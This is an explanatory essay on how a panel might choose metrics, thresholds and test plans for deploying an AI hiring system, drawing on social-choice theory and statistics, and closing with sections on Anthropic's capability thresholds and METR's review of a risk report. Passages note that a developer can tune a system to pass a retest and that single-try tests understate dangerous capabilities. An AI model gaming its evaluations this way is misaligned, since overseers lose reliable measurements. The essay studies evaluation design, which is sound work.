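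The choice of rule matters because the same votes can produce different winners. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, give an example with eleven voters and four candidates, here called W, X, Y and Z:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | W, Y, X, Z |
| 1 | W, Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Y, W, X, Z |
| 5 | X, Z, W, Y |

W beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. X wins if a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. Y wins under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to those voters' next choices.

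In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet three modest-sounding conditions at once. The conditions are that no single voter dictates the result, that the group prefers X to Y whenever everyone in it does, and that the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.

Flanigan and Volić report that instant-runoff voting and head-to-head methods picked the same winner more than 99% of the time in a database of about 3,000 real elections. But a panel of nine people choosing technical criteria is not much like an electorate, so it should settle its voting rule before anyone can work out whom that rule favours.

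### Voting on metrics

Suppose the panel wants to choose three of four proposed metrics. Metric A is the share of qualified applicants the system rejects, B is the share of qualified applicants among those it passes to recruiters, and C is the gap in selection rates between two groups. D is how much more often the system wrongly rejects disabled applicants than others. Six members approve A, B and C, and the other three approve only D.

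Bachmann and colleagues point out that this is multi-winner voting, in which a group picks several options instead of one. The simplest method is to count approvals. A, B and C get six each and D gets three, so A, B and C win and a third of the panel gets nothing. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) note in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that counting approvals can leave even a 49% minority with none of its choices.

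Proportional approval voting avoids this by giving each member less credit for every further success. A member counts 1 for the first approved metric on the list, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. The set with the highest total wins:

- A, B and C: 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11
- A, B and D: 6 × (1 + 1/2) + 3 × 1 = 12

So D replaces C, though it could equally replace A or B, since the six members approve all three. The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed the method in 1895, and Sweden briefly used a simplified version in the early 1900s.

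The new list also passes a fairness test that Aziz and colleagues call justified representation. When *n* people choose *k* options, the test requires that in any group of *n*/*k* people who all approve the same option, at least one approves something on the final list. Here *n*/*k* is 9/3, or three, and exactly three people want D, so the list A, B, C fails. Aziz and colleagues prove that some list always passes and that proportional approval voting always finds one. Proportional approval voting also satisfies a stronger version of the test, in which larger groups can deserve several options. On this panel, the stronger version would entitle the six members to two.

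### A seat that works as a veto

The system must meet every criterion, so adding metric D has given three members the power to keep the system out of use however well it does on A and B. A committee seat would give them less power, because if a minority wins one seat in three, the holders of the other two can outvote it.

This power is also one-sided, because members who fear a particular harm can use their metric to stop the system, but members who want it running by the spring cannot choose a metric that lets it through. Proportional voting on criteria therefore isn't proportional representation, since it gives a cautious minority more than its share of power and an eager minority none. That may be right when applicants are the ones harmed by mistakes.

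The scoring is also a problem. Proportional approval voting assumes that a member who gets two metrics out of three has most of what they wanted, but Bachmann and colleagues model each stakeholder as having minimum requirements. If the six members would refuse any system that hadn't been tested on C, then swapping C for D gains three people's consent at the loss of six others'.

If these are requirements, the obvious choice is to use all four metrics, though this raises the risk that a good system fails through bad luck. With the earlier figure of 5% per metric, that risk rises from 14% with three metrics to 19% with four. The increase seems acceptable in exchange for the consent of a third of the panel, and a larger test sample would reduce it. Proportional voting is more useful when members have proposed, say, 30 metrics and the panel needs a shortlist that doesn't ignore anyone.

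### Nine numbers, one threshold

The panel asks each member for the largest selection gap they would tolerate, in percentage points. The answers are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The table shows the thresholds that several rules produce from these answers, and the thresholds they produce if the last member says 30 instead of 10.

| Rule | Threshold | If the last member says 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.67 | 6.89 |
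| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Largest gap that seven of nine accept | 3 | 3 |
| Largest gap that all nine accept | 1 | 1 |

A single extreme answer moves the mean by more than two points. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, add that a mean makes sense only if the scale isn't arbitrary. For example, two members might want to limit wrongful rejections to 5% and 20%, which average to 12.5%. If they had written "1 in 20" and "1 in 5", the average would be 1 in 12.5, or 8%. The median only requires ranking the answers from low to high, so it doesn't have this problem.

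The median can also be justified democratically, since it is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. But only five of the nine members would tolerate a gap of 4, and a panel that wants consensus needs more. Requiring seven members to accept the gap means using the third-lowest answer. Dietrich and List call such rules quantile rules, and recommend them for finding a value that only a minority considers too high.

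The threshold also depends on what happens if too few members agree. The threshold of 3 assumes that the system stays out of use until seven members accept the gap it may have. If the employer could instead deploy the system without any limit, seven members would have to agree to impose one. Assuming that each member opposes any limit tighter than their own answer, the strictest limit with seven supporters is 6, twice as loose as before, although the nine opinions and the required majority are the same.

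The median has a reputation for accuracy as well as fairness. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.75%. Dietrich and List prove that under ideal conditions the median gets more reliable as the group grows. The median can therefore help the panel estimate facts, such as how many qualified applicants the recruiters miss now. It is much less help in choosing the limit on a selection gap, because no measurement can show which limit is right.

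### When lying pays

Members can also misstate their views to move the result. Someone who wants a limit of 6 and expects a mean of 4.67 can raise the mean to 6 by answering 18. The same person can't gain by misstating their view if the group uses the median, because an answer of 6, 18 or 100 leaves the median at 4 and an answer below 4 lowers it to 3.

This protection depends on preferences being *single-peaked*, which means that each member has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median favourite then beats any other value in a head-to-head vote. In 1980 Hervé Moulin identified every rule that treats voters alike, never picks a value when everyone prefers another, and lets no voter gain by lying. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates his result that these rules are all generalised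 medians. To build one, the panel adds eight fixed numbers to its nine votes and takes the median of all 17. Four zeros and four very high numbers give the ordinary median. Six zeros and two very high numbers give the third-lowest vote, so members can't gain by lying under the seven-of-nine rule either.

The protection fails if preferences have more than one peak. Suppose a member who answered 3 thinks the developer would meet a limit of 4 by using a different cut-off score for each group, but could meet a limit of 5 without doing so. The member considers separate cut-offs unfair, and so likes 3 best, then 5, then 4. Answering 3 honestly gives a median of 4, but answering 10 gives a median of 5, which the member prefers.

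Moulin's result is about the value each person likes best, but the panel asked for the largest gap each member would tolerate. A member who could accept a gap of 6 but would much rather have 2 has a good reason to say 2. The panel can get honest answers by asking for favourite values instead, but then it won't learn what members would accept.

Members can also trade votes across metrics, because Moulin's guarantee covers only one number at a time. If one member cares mostly about wrongful rejections and another mostly about the selection gap, each can vote as the other wishes on the metric they care less about, and both can get a result they prefer.

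### Why choosing both together is hard

Bachmann and colleagues call it an open problem to select metrics and thresholds simultaneously, ideally with some guarantee of fairness. Choosing the metrics with one method and the thresholds with another can produce absurd results, even when both methods are good.

Suppose the panel has settled on metrics A, B and C, and a majority finds each threshold strict enough:

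| Members | At most 10 wrongful rejections per 100 | At least 70% of those passed on are qualified | Selection gap of at most 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | accept | accept | refuse |
| 2 | refuse | accept | accept |
| 2 | accept | refuse | accept |
| 1 | accept | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | refuse | accept | refuse |
| 1 | refuse | refuse | accept |
| **Accept in total** | **5** | **5** | **5** |

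Each threshold has the support of five of the nine members, but no member accepts all three. If the system only just met the criteria, all nine would object to deploying it.

This can't happen with two thresholds, because two groups of five on a panel of nine must share at least one member. With three thresholds, there may be no member who accepts all of them. Requiring seven acceptances for each threshold helps, since at most two members can then reject each one, and at least three must accept all three. With five thresholds, though, there may again be no member who accepts them all. The panel can only be sure that seven people accept the whole list if it votes on the whole list.

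Separate votes can also produce a list stricter than any member wanted. High precision, a low miss rate and similar selection rates can be hard to achieve together, as Chouldechova's equation showed. Suppose that on a panel of nine, three members would relax the limit on precision, three the limit on misses and three the limit on the gap in selection rates. Six members want the strict value on each question, so the median is strict every time. The panel then demands all three strict limits, which perhaps no developer can meet together.

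Dietrich and List give a similar example from economics. Three experts each estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output, and each expert's third figure is the product of the first two. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion.

They also prove that no clever rule can avoid the problem entirely. When three or more quantities constrain one another, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

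- It works for any set of individually consistent opinions.
- Its results are always consistent.
- It treats all members alike.
- It doesn't favour one of two competing opinions in advance.
- It decides each quantity only from opinions about that quantity.
- It keeps its answer when another member comes round to that answer.

Dietrich and List show that any rule that resists lying must satisfy both of the last two conditions, although these seem the easiest to give up. So to get consistent thresholds, the panel must either accept some opportunity for manipulation or drop one of the other conditions.

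Another flaw in voting on metrics first and thresholds later is that members cannot sensibly vote on whether to include a metric without knowing which rule will set its threshold. Suppose proportional voting has put metric D on the list because three of the nine members care about disabled applicants. Those three want a limit of 2 extra wrongful rejections per 100. The other six never wanted the metric and propose 50. Neither rule produces a compromise. The median is 50, which almost any system would meet, so D protects nobody. Under the seven-of-nine rule, the limit is the third-lowest answer, 2, which is exactly what the three members asked for.

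Asking people to rank complete lists instead is impractical because there are too many combinations. Choosing 3 metrics from 10 gives 120 sets. With five possible thresholds for each metric, each set has 125 versions, which makes 15,000 lists in all.

### Work on the open problem since May 2026

No paper from the months since then appears to solve the problem, but a few come close. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron, 2026) studies elections in which only some combinations of candidates are allowed. It doesn't discuss deployment criteria, but the panel's problem fits its model if each candidate is a metric with a particular threshold, such as "selection gap of at most 4 points". An allowed outcome would then contain at most three candidates and at most one threshold for each metric.

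An example from the paper shows why the panel should apply such limits during the count, not after it. Suppose each of several metrics has a loose and a strict threshold, and 51% of voters rank all the loose thresholds above all the strict ones, while 49% do the reverse. A proportional method produces a ranking that alternates between loose and strict thresholds. But if the organisers then go down the ranking and skip any metric that already has a threshold, they pick the loose one every time, and 49% of voters get none of the strict thresholds they preferred.

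Kwacz and colleagues avoid this with a rule that adds one candidate at a time, always for the group with the strongest unmet claim, and considers only candidates that the constraints still allow. They prove that the outcome is proportional if the constraints form a *matroid*, which means that whenever one allowed set is larger than another, the smaller set can gain a member from the larger one and still be allowed. The panel's constraints form a matroid because a longer list of criteria always contains a metric that a shorter list lacks. So a panel could use the rule to choose metrics and thresholds in one step, with proportionality guaranteed.

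The guarantee no longer holds if the panel also excludes lists that no developer could meet, because the constraints may not form a matroid. For example, one very strict criterion might rule out two moderate ones that are compatible with each other. Members would also have to rank dozens of candidate criteria. The rule allocates criteria as if they were seats, but even a proportional share of the list gives a minority a full veto.

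*Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2026) starts from preferences much like the panel's minimum requirements. Each voter has a lower and an upper limit on every issue and approves only candidates within all of those limits. The paper shows how to select a proportional set of candidates without asking each voter about every candidate. But its efficient method needs a large electorate, and the panel needs to select the limits themselves, not candidates.

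### Judging whole packages

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* which options a society should consent to, with no fixed number of winners. One coauthor, Boehmer, also worked on the paper that posed the open problem. In their model, voters score the options and mark the ones they find acceptable. An option can fail because too few voters accept it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

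Suppose a facilitator draws up 12 options for the panel, each a complete package of metrics and thresholds. Dong and colleagues favour a rule called the approval-weighted veto core, which gives a group more power to block a package when the group is larger and when fewer people approve of the package. If three of the nine members reject a package that the other six accept, they can block it only if all three prefer at least 7 of the other 11 packages to it. A lone objector can block only the package they like least. Five objectors can block any package, because it no longer has majority support.

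This addresses the problem of the seat that works as a veto. A minority can exclude the packages that are worst for it, but it can't block everything by winning one criterion. Bachmann and colleagues suggest a related method, the proportional veto core, for ruling out model designs that people find unacceptable.

Dong and colleagues also tested their rules on five datasets, which included 319 cases in which people had judged four AI-written answers to an ethical question. In 50 of these cases, accepting every answer with majority approval let through an answer that a minority should have been able to block in proportion to its size. In 52 cases, a purely proportional veto let through an answer that fewer than half the people approved. The approval-weighted veto made neither mistake in any of the datasets, as the theory guarantees.

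On a panel that needs seven votes to approve a package, three members can already block anything, so the veto core would add protection only for groups of one or two. The veto core also assumes that members vote truthfully, but a member can easily lie by ranking a disliked package last and marking it unacceptable. Dong and colleagues leave incentives for later work.

Packages could also be combinations of results, such as 8 wrongful rejections per 100 with a selection gap of 5 points. Members would mark the combinations they accept, and the panel would not need to choose thresholds. But the set of accepted combinations can be hard to describe. For example, a gap of 5 points might be acceptable only when there are few wrongful rejections. Dong and colleagues don't know whether such sets always have a short description when the possible combinations form a continuous range. A developer needs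 to know what to build, and "at most 10 wrongful rejections per 100 and a gap of at most 4 points" is much easier to work with.

For nine people, a less elegant procedure is probably good enough. The members state their limits privately. A statistician then uses those limits to draft five or six complete packages, including at least one built around each minority's main demand, and throws out any that are arithmetically impossible. The panel votes on the rest, and a package needs seven acceptances. Whoever drafts the packages has a lot of influence, so any three members should be able to add a package of their own.

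### Mixing systems until everyone accepts

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, aim for an outcome that everyone accepts. They allow the employer to use several systems at once, an option the panel has not yet considered. They call such a mix a lottery. For example, the employer could send a random 25% of applications to one system, 60% to another and 15% to a third.

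In one example, three people score three systems from 0 to 1, and each person refuses any option that scores below their own minimum. The score of a mix is the average of the systems' scores, weighted by each system's share of the mix.

| Person | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Minimum | Score of the mix (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
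| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

For instance, Person 1's score for the mix is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64. Each system on its own has at least one person who refuses it, but all three people accept the mix.

Sometimes no mix of systems satisfies everyone. If one person values only system 1, another values only system 2, and each insists on a share of at least 60%, they cannot both be satisfied. Knowing this, the employer can stop looking for a compromise and ask the developer for a better system. Whenever no mix of *m* systems works, there is a group of at most *m* people whose requirements conflict, and the method can identify them without extra questions.

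The people never have to state their scores or minimums. They only answer yes or no to proposed mixes, which is far easier for a lay member than explaining why a system deserves 0.6. The basic method works like this:

1. Propose a mix that satisfies every requirement learned so far.
2. Ask the remaining people, one by one, whether they accept it. If they all do, stop.
3. When someone refuses, work out exactly which mixes that person would accept. Ask about each system alone, then about mixes of one system they accept and one they refuse, narrowing down the share at which a no becomes a yes.
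4. Add this requirement to the others and go back to the first step. If no mix satisfies them all, stop and report that none exists.

In the example, person 3 accepts system 3 and refuses system 1. Person 3 also accepts a mix of the two when system 3's share is at least 12.5%. Asking about mixes where that share is a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on would reveal this threshold.

Choo and colleagues work out how the number of questions grows with the number of people *n*, the number of systems *m* and the step size ε in which people's scores and minimums vary. Each formula leaves out a constant factor:

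| | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| To learn one person's requirement | *m* log(1/ε) |
| Basic method, at worst | *n*² + *nm* log(1/ε) |
| Method that samples people at random, on average | *nm* log *n* + min(*n*, *m*³ log *n*) × *m* log(1/ε) |
| Minimum for any method that is always right, at worst | (*n* − min(*n*, *m*)) + (min(*n*, *m*) − 1) log(1/ε) |

With nine people, three systems, steps of 0.1 and base-2 logarithms, the formula for the basic method gives about 170 questions, and the minimum is about 13. Even 170 would be manageable, at about 19 per person. Random sampling helps only in much larger groups. With three systems and 10,000 people, it requires collecting the full requirements of a few hundred people, though proposals must still be checked with everyone.

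The step size cannot be zero. If scores could take any value, the only acceptable mix might be a single point, and no finite number of yes-or-no questions would be guaranteed to find it.

Unanimity is hard to reach, so a panel might settle for the mix that the most people accept. Choo and colleagues prove that finding this mix is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case, even when everyone's scores are known. A panel of nine is small enough to avoid this problem, because a computer can quickly check each of the 36 possible groups of seven members.

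Strategic answers are a more serious problem, which Choo and colleagues deliberately set aside. Person 3 would be satisfied with a 12.5% share for system 3. But if person 3 knew the others' minimums and refused anything below 23%, the other two could still accept a mix that met this demand, so here too, requiring unanimity rewards holding out.

### Who gets the worse system

A mix of two systems can satisfy everyone's criteria on average, but only one system assesses each applicant. Suppose system X wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants and system Y wrongly rejects 22%. If X handles two-thirds of the applications and Y handles the rest, the overall rate is 10%, which meets the panel's limit. But Y is more than five times as likely as X to wrongly reject a qualified applicant.

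The employer could reply that the draw is random, so every qualified applicant starts with the same 10% risk. Applicants already face a similar lottery when their application goes to a strict or a generous recruiter. This defence is reasonable if the draw is random. But if Y mostly handles applications in one language or for one type of job, the 10% average hides a group that faces a 22% risk every time.

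Even with a fair draw, a rejected applicant may not be satisfied, because they have only one application and one result, while the designer of a mix thinks about the whole set of applicants. The employer would have to explain that the other system might well have accepted the same application, and that the employer kept the worse system because some panel members valued something else about it.

The mathematics depends on the same assumption, because Choo and colleagues adopt standard expected utility theory, in which a good enough chance of a good outcome makes up for some chance of a bad one. Many requirements don't allow that trade-off. A member who insists that every rejection come with a checkable reason won't be satisfied if only two-thirds do. Absolute limits exist to prevent such trade-offs.

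Setting a limit on the average across systems is fair to people who experience that average. Each recruiter reads applications from every system in the mix, so a limit on weak applications can reasonably apply to the mix as a whole. Applicants don't experience the average, so the limits that protect them should apply to each system separately. System Y fails under those limits, so the employer can't use it for any share of the applications.

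## Testing the system and deciding whether it passes

The same system can pass or fail even a precise criterion, such as "at most 10 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants", depending on which applications the testers choose, how many they use and how they handle uncertainty. The panel should therefore agree on a test plan when it agrees on the criteria, or at the latest before anyone sees a result.

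### What the test plan has to fix

The test needs *held-out data*, which here means applications the developer has never seen. Otherwise the system may have learned the right answers already. An outside tester should collect and keep these applications. If the system fails and the developer learns which applicants it got wrong, the developer can adjust the system to suit those people, so a second test needs new applications.

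The testers also need a rule for borderline applicants. Suppose the system rejected 80 of 960 clearly qualified applicants and all 40 borderline ones. If the borderline applicants count as unqualified, the rate of wrongful rejection is 8.3% and the system passes. If they count as qualified, the rate is 12% and it fails. The panel can easily agree in January that a third recruiter will settle such cases without seeing the system's answer, but by December everyone will know which classification gives the result they want.

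Each extra attempt, like each extra metric, gives the system another chance to pass by luck. The plan should limit the number of attempts and require testers to report all of them, including any the developer abandoned halfway.

For dangerous abilities, the plan must also specify how many tries the model gets at each task. One try is realistic for the hiring system, which decides once on each application, but someone who wants a chatbot's help with a cyberattack can ask repeatedly. If the model succeeds in 10% of tries, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so a test with only one try would badly understate the danger.

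The sample size also matters, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the error rate. If testers find 9 wrongful rejections among 100 qualified applicants, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 16%. That range is a 95% confidence interval, which is calculated by a method whose range contains the true rate in about 95% of tests. With 900 wrongful rejections among 10,000 qualified applicants, the interval shrinks to between 8.4% and 9.6%.

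A statistician can work out the necessary sample in advance. Suppose the panel wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below its limit *L*, and it wants a system with a true rate of *r* to have a 90% chance of passing. The number of qualified applicants needed is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*L*(1 − *L*)) + 1.28 × √(*r*(1 − *r*))) ÷ (*L* − *r*)]²,

where 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and 1.28 from the 90% chance of passing. With a limit of 10%, a system that wrongly rejects 7% needs a test on about 750 qualified applicants, and one that wrongly rejects 9% needs about 7,400. If 10,000 qualified people apply each year, collecting 7,400 of them takes nine months, and two recruiters have to judge every one. A developer who knows this at the start will aim well below the limit.

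### Failures that should almost never happen

Some failures, such as sending a rejected applicant the reasons for somebody else's rejection, are so rare that testers may see none. That doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, *n* trials would all go well with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 trials. So 299 trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is under 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995 trials. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, the rate is probably below 3/*n*.

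A test that allows no failures can reject a good system. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. The panel could instead allow one failure in 473 trials, which gives the same confidence and cuts that system's chance of failing the test to 8%.

But the panel has to choose between these two tests beforehand. Suppose the testers run 299 trials, see one failure, and then decide to continue to 473. Each test alone gives a system with a true failure rate of 1% about a 5% chance of passing. Switching to the second test after failing the first raises that chance to 7.6%.

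These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers who send the system 299 nearly identical applications learn little more than they would from one.

### Who bears the doubt

When a result falls close to the limit, those for and against deployment can both claim that the data support them. In this example, the panel has allowed the selection rates of two groups to differ by at most 4 percentage points. Testers run 5,000 applicants from each group through the system, which selects about 30% of them, and measure a gap of 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The estimate is within the limit, but the upper end of the interval is above it.

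The panel can avoid the argument by deciding in advance whether an inconclusive result counts for or against the system. For a test of this size, the table shows how often each of three possible rules would pass a system with a comfortably acceptable true gap of 2 points and one with an unacceptable true gap of 6 points.

| Rule for passing | Largest measured gap that passes | Chance of passing if the true gap is 2 | Chance of passing if the true gap is 6 |
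|---|---|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval is within the limit | 2.2 | 59% | under 0.1% |
| The estimate is within the limit | 4.0 | 99% | 1% |
| The lower end of the interval is within the limit | 5.8 | almost 100% | 41% |

The top rule requires the developer to show that the system is acceptable, while the bottom rule requires objectors to show that it isn't. Under the middle rule, which looks neutral, a system whose true gap is slightly above 4 passes almost half the time.

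The choice also affects how much testing the developer wants to do. The developer benefits from a small, imprecise test if the system passes unless the test proves it unacceptable, but has a reason to pay for a large test if it must prove the system acceptable. With about 25,000 applicants per group, a measured gap of 3.2 would pass even under the strictest rule.

For the hiring system, the strictest rule seems right, because the applicants would suffer from a mistake and they did not choose the size of the test. But the rule rejects a good system 41% of the time, which also harms applicants if the recruiters are worse than the system. The remedy is a larger sample, since the employer can pay for more testing more easily than applicants can bear the harm from a lenient rule.

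Even "95%" needs a definition, because it can be read in two ways. A 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If the panel instead asks for 95% confidence that the gap is below the limit, the full 5% can go at the upper end, which lowers that end to 4.7. The result here is the same either way, but a measured gap of 2.3 would fail under the first reading and pass under the second.

### Certifying a system in two stages

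*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a procedure that separates the value judgment from the measurement. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions under which the system must work. Then a statistical test computes an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system is certified only if that bound is no higher than the acceptable rate. The authority must publish the acceptable rate before the test, and Levy and Perl insist that the choice of rate must not be delegated to the developer.

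This division of labour fits the hiring case well. The panel would do stage one, and an outside tester would do stage two. Anyone could repeat the test against the same limit, and a bad result would invalidate the certificate. Companies often document their procedures instead, but a test can't disprove a description of a procedure.

The test itself is less suited to the panel. Levy and Perl rely on two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which measure how well a neural network copes with small disturbances. For an image of a pedestrian, it works like this:

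1. Make many random small changes to the image, such as glare or noise, within a fixed maximum size.
2. Run each altered image through the network and record how confident the network is in its best wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often the score would cross the level that counts as a failure.
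5. Repeat this for a random sample of images, average the results, and add a margin for sampling error.

The method doesn't need access to the network's internals, which is useful when a developer wants to keep its model secret. But it tests only images that the network already classified correctly. Applied to hiring, it would take qualified applicants whom the system accepted and check whether rewording a sentence changes the answer. A system that wrongly rejects 14% of qualified applicants could still do extremely well, because those applicants would be left out of the calculation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate doesn't cover fairness or explanations. The panel could use the method as an additional check on stability, but not to test its main criterion.

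### One in a billion

Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with a car's emergency braking system, for which they borrow aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour. They note, without giving the number, that developers can calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99% confidence.

It is enormous. By the same reasoning as before, testers would need about 4.6 billion trials without a single failure. Levy and Perl propose to use Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far an average can stray from the truth. To guarantee at 99% confidence that the true rate exceeds the measured one by no more than a margin *t*, the formula requires

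*n* = ln(100) ÷ (2*t*²)

trials. With *t* at one in a billion, that comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million trials per second, the 4.6 billion would take 77 minutes, and Hoeffding's number would take about 73,000 years. The formula is so demanding because it works for any failure rate and takes no advantage of the fact that this one is close to zero. Levy and Perl acknowledge that such bounds are very conservative and could keep out systems that are safe enough.

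The units don't match either. The aviation limit applies to an hour of operation, while each trial is a single image. If a camera takes 30 images a second and any one error counts as a failure, the limit per image is about 100,000 times stricter than the hourly limit.

Assuming a normal distribution lets testers estimate the rate of failures that they never observed. Suppose 1,000 altered images give an average score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a normal distribution would put about one score in a billion above it. But the highest of the 1,000 scores would probably be about 0.36, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve beyond that point, where the testers have no data.

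A small error in the assumed shape of the curve greatly changes the estimated failure rate. If the scores follow a similar curve with slightly fatter tails (Student's *t* with 10 degrees of freedom), the failure rate is about 1 in 38,000. A normality check on a few hundred scores can easily miss that difference, because nearly all the scores it tests come from the middle of the curve.

Levy and Perl cite evidence that the method is accurate. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, its estimates came within 1% of exact calculations. In a test that gave a language model sentences with typing errors added, the scores were not normally distributed, but the estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. That accuracy is impressive for a limit of 10%, but it is very little evidence that the method would work for a limit of one in a billion, because an error of 0.17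 points is 1.7 million times that limit.

Levy and Perl concede that the formal guarantee no longer holds when the scores aren't normally distributed. One of their remedies is to narrow the range of conditions until the scores do fit, and to state openly which conditions the certificate leaves out. But this means choosing the test after seeing the data. A braking system might be certified for every condition except low winter sun, so the panel would need to decide beforehand how much narrowing it would accept.

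The braking example contains no results from a real braking system, and Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept. Their most useful contribution is the order of the two stages. A panel would do better to choose its own numerical limit, one that it can feasibly test, and to keep watching for rarer failures after deployment.

### When a vote is still necessary

A good test plan settles most borderline results without a vote, but some questions still require judgment, such as whether a recruiter could check a given reason for rejection or whether a fault in the testing software spoiled the result. These questions need the second collective decision that Bachmann and colleagues allow for, and the panel might appoint three judges to make it.

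The three judges can easily contradict themselves as a group. Suppose they report as follows:

| Judge | Wrongful rejections within the limit | Reasons checkable | Gap between groups within the limit | Should the system pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

The judges vote two to one that the system meets each criterion. It must meet every criterion to pass, and by majority vote it does. Yet all three judges think it should fail, because each thinks it misses at least one. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because the same thing can happen when a court votes separately on the elements of a case. The panel could run into a similar problem when choosing its thresholds, but there the members wanted different things, whereas the judges agree on what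 the system must do and disagree only about whether it does it.

Having judges vote on each criterion uses their knowledge more fully than having them vote only on the overall verdict, but it is less cautious, so neither method is always better. Suppose three judges decide by majority, and each is right about each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others. A system that meets all three criteria passes 72% of the time when the judges vote on each criterion, and 52% of the time when they vote on the overall verdict. A system that fails one criterion passes 8.3% of the time with separate votes and 4.5% of the time with a single vote.

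The panel already decided how cautious to be when it chose who bears the burden of proof, so it can have the judges vote on each criterion and count a criterion as met only if all three agree. Whatever voting rule the panel prefers, it must choose it before the judges report. Otherwise the chair could get either result in the table by choosing which question to ask.

### When a company cannot rule out a danger

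In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models because it might help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. In one trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet, which Anthropic judged too close to its level of concern.

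This is the strictest rule in the table above, applied to a capability. Because doubt counted against the developer, the safeguards came into force without proof that the model was dangerous. Anthropic could accept that rule because the consequence was extra protection rather than no release. A company would find it much harder to apply if every doubtful result kept a product off the market.

Developers occasionally cancel a planned release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, over safety concerns that researchers had raised, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), a comparison of how 15 news outlets covered the decision.

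### Asking the staff

Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its best tests of individual research tasks no longer help much because they have become too easy for its models, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. So the company has also surveyed its staff. None of the 16 employees it asked about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

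Sixteen people are too few to settle much. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, getting no yes answers would be consistent with up to 17% of the staff believing the answer is yes. The 16 also work for the company whose model they are judging.

The risk report that Anthropic published that month also relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic framed them poorly. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests and the survey itself, so outsiders could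 not check much of the evidence.

Even if people accurately report how much faster they work, a survey of them can't show by itself whether a threshold for overall progress has been crossed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. These figures could both be right, because research also needs computing power for experiments and part of the progress comes from training on more computers. Speeding up the researchers therefore speeds up overall progress much less. In Cotra's simple model, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to double the pace of progress, and even faster to sustain that pace.

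### Just under two

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets a numerical threshold. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97.

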